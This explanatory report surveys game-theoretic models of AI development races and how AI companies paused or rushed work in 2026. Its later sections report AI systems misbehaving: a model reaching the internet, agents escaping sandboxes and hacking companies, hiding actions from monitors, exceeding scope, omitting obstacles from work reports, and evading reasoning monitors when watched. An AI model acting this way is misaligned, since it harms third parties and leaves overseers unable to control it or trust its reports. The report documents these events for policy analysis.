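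A government subsidy for the more careful developer can backfire. If being careful means expecting to lose more in a disaster, subsidising the less careful developer is often better, because it may cut its safety drastically if it falls behind, while a careful developer would cut its safety only a little.

If being careful instead means believing that safety is hard to achieve, subsidising the careful developer raises safety when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When their beliefs are closer, the same subsidy can lower safety. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many parameter values but did not prove them in general. They also mention earlier work by Han's team in which taxing unsafe development could lead to over-regulation but subsidising safe development could not.

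### When to reveal capabilities

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team that is even slightly ahead always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. Their two states also trade safety against performance, but a state with a performance lead of *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5 and 99% if *m* is 50.

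More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety is more likely to win them. Decisiveness also determines whether states should reveal their capabilities. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Most races are therefore safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

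They use the atomic bomb to illustrate the danger of ignorance. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

If AI races are very decisive, inspectors who reveal capabilities could do harm when the rivals are two companies a few weeks apart, but would be less likely to when the rivals are countries many months apart. The model concerns knowledge of capabilities rather than safeguards, so this result is not an objection to inspectors who report only whether a rival is keeping its safety promises.

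The race is also more dangerous when the loser's safety strongly affects the overall risk. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care and has a reason to rely on the other's.

A larger lead may not help if the laggard is hostile and can use its technology before catching up. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard waits to catch up before using a risky technology if the rivalry is moderate or if it isn't very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. This is plausibly because a state that is far behind has little to lose from a dangerous gamble if it expects defeat to be almost as bad as a disaster.

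### When the most reckless developer decides

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers that each choose how loosely to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more useful in competition. But if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, which is the same for all, the technology causes a disaster that harms every developer. The overall risk therefore depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

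A developer with tighter restrictions than its least careful rival gives up some of its chance of winning without reducing the risk, so it loosens them until they match that rival's. In any stable outcome, all the developers have equally loose restrictions. The developer that cares most about winning relative to avoiding disaster determines how loose those restrictions can be, so persuading the others to care more about safety would have no effect.

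A developer gains nothing by keeping its own restrictions if every other developer has already removed all of theirs. Complete recklessness is therefore always a possible outcome, even if every developer would prefer a safer one. It is the only possible outcome when a technical advantage is decisive enough, even if winning is worth very little compared with the harm from a disaster. Polborn notes that in less decisive races, developers could avoid a needlessly reckless outcome by moving one after another rather than all at once. This gives some support for a developer going first in public.

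Polborn also finds that developers can be more reckless in a race between two than in a race among many. Suppose each developer values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a disaster, and the technical advantage is fairly decisive (10 on Polborn's scale). If one of two equal developers loosens its restrictions by 1%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5%, and it would accept about 0.24 percentage points of extra risk for that gain. One of ten equal developers would raise its chance only from 10% to 10.9% by doing the same, so it would accept about 0.09 points.

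This is true when winning is worth less than avoiding a disaster. If winning were worth ten times as much as avoiding a disaster, five rivals would be more reckless than two. The result also depends on every developer having the same danger level, rather than each adding a separate chance of disaster.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that making a shared disaster worse does not slow the race. In the model, two states each decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The leader pays a cost and gets most or all of the prize if the AGI is safe. If it isn't, both states suffer the same loss.

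Suppose two states can each deploy AGI, which has a 0.8 probability of being safe. Safe AGI is worth 30 to the leader and nothing to the follower, while unsafe AGI causes a disaster in which each state loses 100. Deployment costs the leader 10. The leader therefore expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6, and the follower expects −0.2 × 100 = −20. Each state would rather lead than follow, so both race to deploy, although neither would lose anything if neither deployed.

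The expected loss from disaster is 20 for both the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect which position a state prefers. A state prefers leading if the prize is worth more than 12.5, however terrible the disaster would be. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth at least 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If each state lost 200 in a disaster, the region would extend from 12.5 to 62.5.

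The loss cancels because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy an equally risky AGI. Suppose instead that the chance is 90%, the prize is 30 and a disaster costs 100. Waiting is then worth −18, and deploying is still better at −6. But if a disaster costs 1,000, waiting is worth −180 and deploying −186, so the state prefers to wait. The threat of a severe enough disaster can therefore deter a state from deploying if it sees even a small chance that its rival will wait.

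Tan contrasts his result with RAND's model of the same race, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. He says the RAND model describes states choosing whether to start a race, while his describes states already in one. Because his model assumes that the rival will not hold back, it is not evidence against trying to make an agreement.

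A state's confidence in the safety of its own AGI can make the race worse. Suppose each state thinks its own AGI would be safe with a probability of 0.8 and its rival's with a probability of only 0.7, though at most one of them can be right about whose is safer. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, each calculates that deploying first reduces its expected losses by 10, which is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. Each would then want to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, and the more it feared a disaster, the harder it would race.

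Tan considers two ways to change these incentives. One is liability, which gives the leader a loss that the follower doesn't share. If the leader also had to pay 100 after a disaster, it would no longer deploy at an expected loss to itself. For it to take full account of its rival's loss too, the payment would have to be 200. Tan would require the money before deployment, and expects liability to work best for disasters that society survives.

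The other remedy is to share the prize. In this example, if the follower is guaranteed 40% of it, neither state has reason to rush until the prize is worth 62.5, which is also when deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states combined. The windfall clause uses the same idea, but sharing needs a much stronger guarantee if the winner can dominate everyone else.

Tan also thinks that verification would help while neither state is close to AGI, because each could see that it had time. Near the end of the race, verification could make things worse, because a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

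### Where the models disagree

The table compares the models on four questions. Some of the answers about cheaper safety come from changing a number in the model rather than from a separate result in the paper.

| Model | A larger lead | More rivals | More information | Cheaper safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safer | Usually more dangerous | Usually more dangerous | Safer |
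| Han and colleagues | Not included; all start level | More need for regulation in short races | Detecting unsafe work encourages safety in long races | Safer, but in short races carelessness still spreads at moderate risk |
| Jensen and colleagues | Depends on the trade-off and on who can cause a disaster | Main comparisons have two developers | Not varied; developers know each other's situation | Cheaper computing helps only if the trade-off is weak enough |
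| Emery-Xu and colleagues | States compete less if they know they are far apart | Not included; two states | Safer if both capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own, except in very decisive races | Not a main result |
| Polborn | Not included; nobody starts ahead | Safer if winning is worth less than a disaster costs | Not varied | Safer if care costs less competitive advantage |
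| Tan | Safer while the leader can see that its rival is far behind | No change to the main result | Calmer early, more dangerous near the end | A smaller suicide region |

Models disagree about whether a larger lead makes a race safer, mostly because they differ on whether the laggard can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, a larger lead gives it more room to be careful. If the laggard can too, a larger lead may make the laggard more desperate. A policy of keeping the most careful developer in front therefore also needs some way to restrain the developers behind it.

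The models reach different conclusions about the number of rivals because a newcomer has a different effect in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a newcomer is likely to narrow the gap at the front. In Han and colleagues' model, it may be the one careless developer that wins. In Polborn's model, all developers are already level, so a newcomer mainly reduces what each of the others can gain by loosening its restrictions.

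Whether information helps depends on how close the rivals are, how much a small advantage matters, and what the rivals learn. Developers can be provoked into racing if they learn that a rival is close, but discouraged if they know that a rival's unsafe work will be discovered.

Lowering the cost of safeguards usually helps, but it may not end the race. In Han's short race, if the winner takes everything, even a 1% advantage in speed makes carelessness spread. Sharing the prize makes that advantage less valuable, which is why it works in models as different as Bova's and Tan's.

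## What people and companies do under competitive pressure

Formal models assume that developers respond to their rivals in particular ways. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han have used a game to test whether people respond that way. The decisions AI companies made in 2026 are a less controlled test, but they bear more directly on how developers behave.

### An experiment with 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers recruited people online and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe move of 1 step forward and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps.

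Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. An unsafe player earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe player earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Players could see each other's last move, earnings, risk and progress, but they didn't know when the race would end. It lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

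A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe move, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen the unsafe move in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected the 90% group to play safe more often than the 60% group. They also expected people's general taste for risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction, and the two groups behaved almost identically. The researchers added the 10% group only after seeing these players' behaviour. That group did play unsafe somewhat more often. (One caption in the paper states the reverse,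 but the test statistics and regressions point this way.)

The payoffs may explain why the difference between 60% and 90% mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win. In the 90% group, that move carries a 10% risk of a setback and gives an expected score of about 99 points. In the 60% group, the risk is 6.7% and the expected score is about 103, compared with 59 for staying safe. But players in the 90% group often chose the unsafe move, even though a player who always did so against a safe rival could expect only 12 points.

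After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In the clearest one, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. For a player with a 50% chance of moving unsafely after a rival's safe move, that would mean a chance of about 70% after an unsafe one.

The evidence for the pattern in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048), and isn't significant otherwise (p = 0.113). When a player had just played unsafe and their rival safe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

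Even the response to rivals may be weaker than it looks. In the main analysis, when a player had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move next were about 90% higher if the rival had played unsafe. But the rival's unsafe move may itself have been a reply to something the player did earlier, and some pairs may be more reckless than others. A second analysis, which allows for differences between pairs, puts the increase at about a third, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

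### From players to companies

The game differs from AI development most in who suffers from a setback. Careless players risked only their own winnings, whereas much of the harm from a careless AI company could fall on outsiders, so the company has less reason to be careful than the players had. But some people are more careful when others could get hurt, and the experiment didn't test for this.

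The players were also individuals with two minutes to make each move. A company can spend weeks on a decision, and its lawyers, directors and employees can object or resign, though its investors may push the other way.

The experiment didn't compare players who had a rival with people who worked alone, so it can't show that competition made anyone careless, only how behaviour varied within a race. Players also always knew whether their rival had just played safe, which AI companies usually don't know about each other.

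Experts worry a great deal about competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their ratings. They gave "competitive dynamics", meaning races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating.

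The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical precautions, they put it at between 5% and 10%, while five other risks stayed above 10%. They therefore consider racing very dangerous but fairly responsive to precautions. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, either of which is much less severe than extinction. The figures are averages of opinion, and the risk categories overlap, since a race could also make cyberattacks or dangerous capabilities more likely.

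### Who slowed down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic took most of the publicly known steps to slow down in 2026.

| When | What the company did | Reason it gave | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models meant for release | To secure its research systems after the Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
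| August | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | To gather more evidence that its safeguards worked | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments and outside tests of hacking ability | To improve alignment and security | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
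| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | OpenAI released a successor seven weeks later |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic began to wait before using new models for capability research | To slow self-improvement | 14 days for each model |

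### OpenAI's pauses

Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models on some research jobs, and wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Research continued during the summer pause. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed some smaller training runs while the largest remained on hold. Fortune (2026) adds that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. A company loses less by holding back one large run if its researchers can use the time for many small ones.

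Outsiders could not check the pause closely. In a forum discussion, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, one sceptic complains that OpenAI was vague about the dates. Another suspects that the company wanted an excuse for disappointing finances, but gives no evidence. A shortage of computing power is a better-documented alternative explanation. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was so heavily used. A company in that position gives up less by postponing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

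The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

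The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another outside AI safety group, had found several of OpenAI's weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

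OpenAI gave a different reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

OpenAI's safety report on the new model is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This is close to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release. The new Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. The quoted comparisons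 are with the older GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1. But on these measures, even after a seven-week delay, GPT-6.2 was not clearly safer than the model already on sale.

### Anthropic's voluntary measures

Anthropic decided to delay pretraining from November to January, and says no incident prompted the decision. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Amodei as saying the company acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He says the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems, and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

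In July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The hacks may not have caused the November delay, but they gave Anthropic good reason to look hard at its security.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule. METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, so they left before the planned start. The best evidence for the delay is that Anthropic disclosed it in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, although it is hostile to the company.

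The 14-day wait is harder to check. Like the wait Amodei wants the law to require, it exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the wait or keeping a public log of what the model does during it.

Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Reuters reads the difference as a sign of investor pressure. The difference is also what one would expect if Anthropic feared falling behind, since only a legal wait would slow its American rivals too.

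### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta had security incidents too. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after an outside tester misconfigured an evaluation.

KTVU's list of the year's events includes no pause at Google. Mowshowitz reports that Google had two new models in mid-November, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

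xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold. Elon Musk's endorsement of Amodei's call a month later is not evidence that xAI changed its own plans. Any of these companies could have paused work without announcing it, so the public record may understate how much they held back.

### Releases under pressure

The clearest reports of shortened testing predate 2026. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o, and later said that it had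 made its testing more efficient. Automation can speed up testing without making it worse, but it can't easily replace the time people need to discover dangers they hadn't thought to look for.

Anthropic has also released a model without completing work it had promised. In 2023 it promised to define its next, stricter level of safeguards before it reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 at the lower of these levels without the detailed warning-sign tests that the promise covered. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy did set out which capabilities would require the stricter level. The article does not show that competition caused the change, but a company that can revise its own promises can remove one that would delay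 a release.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, only weeks after it had paused over safety. Rodriguez (2026), presenting the 80,000 Hours podcast, says testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Astra often recognised tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it that somebody was reading, so more testing of the same kind might not have settled the question. OpenAI had to decide whether to sell the model without knowing if it was safe, and it knew that rivals could gain from every week it waited.

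Companies can also resist checks that would make their restraint easier to trust. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York Assemblymember Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was developing safeguards governments did not yet require.

### Whether rivals followed, and who lost ground

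Rivals gave OpenAI little sign that they would match its summer pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic did pause some of its training environments that summer, but it was dealing with its own breaches, and nothing suggests that it was responding to OpenAI. In September, according to Siddiqui, Altman discussed a pause coordinated with rivals, but none followed.

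On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its measures, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they called for shared limits on superintelligence and said the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. They did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's.

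OpenAI has also started publishing its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text. In principle, such scores could show rivals whether a company is slowing down. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the scores come from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that they are hard to compare between companies.

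The use of embedded evaluators, which takes a company little time, did spread. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to it, and by mid-November OpenAI had what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

OpenAI may have lost a little ground over the autumn. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored level with Anthropic's best model on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests. By mid-November, Mowshowitz reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly 62, three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and only one point ahead of Google's Neon. On Epoch AI's index, however, it was level with Fable. A three-point gap could easily have other causes, and Anthropic had also paused some of its work.

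It is too early for Anthropic's delay to have affected any ranking. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic began the delay from a strong position, with the leading model on one index and $81 billion from its share sale. A company in third place with less money might have decided differently.

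There are too few cases to tell how much competition affected these decisions, and most of the details come from the companies themselves. Security failures forced some of the pauses. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies by September, as Reuters reported, and Anthropic and OpenAI had investors to reassure. Any of these pressures could make a company more careful or more eager to appear careful.

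The pauses were also short. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Axios in August that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". Pausing may set a company back further as AI does more of the research. Rodriguez says OpenAI's agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do, and warns that a one-month pause could eventually put a company several months behind.
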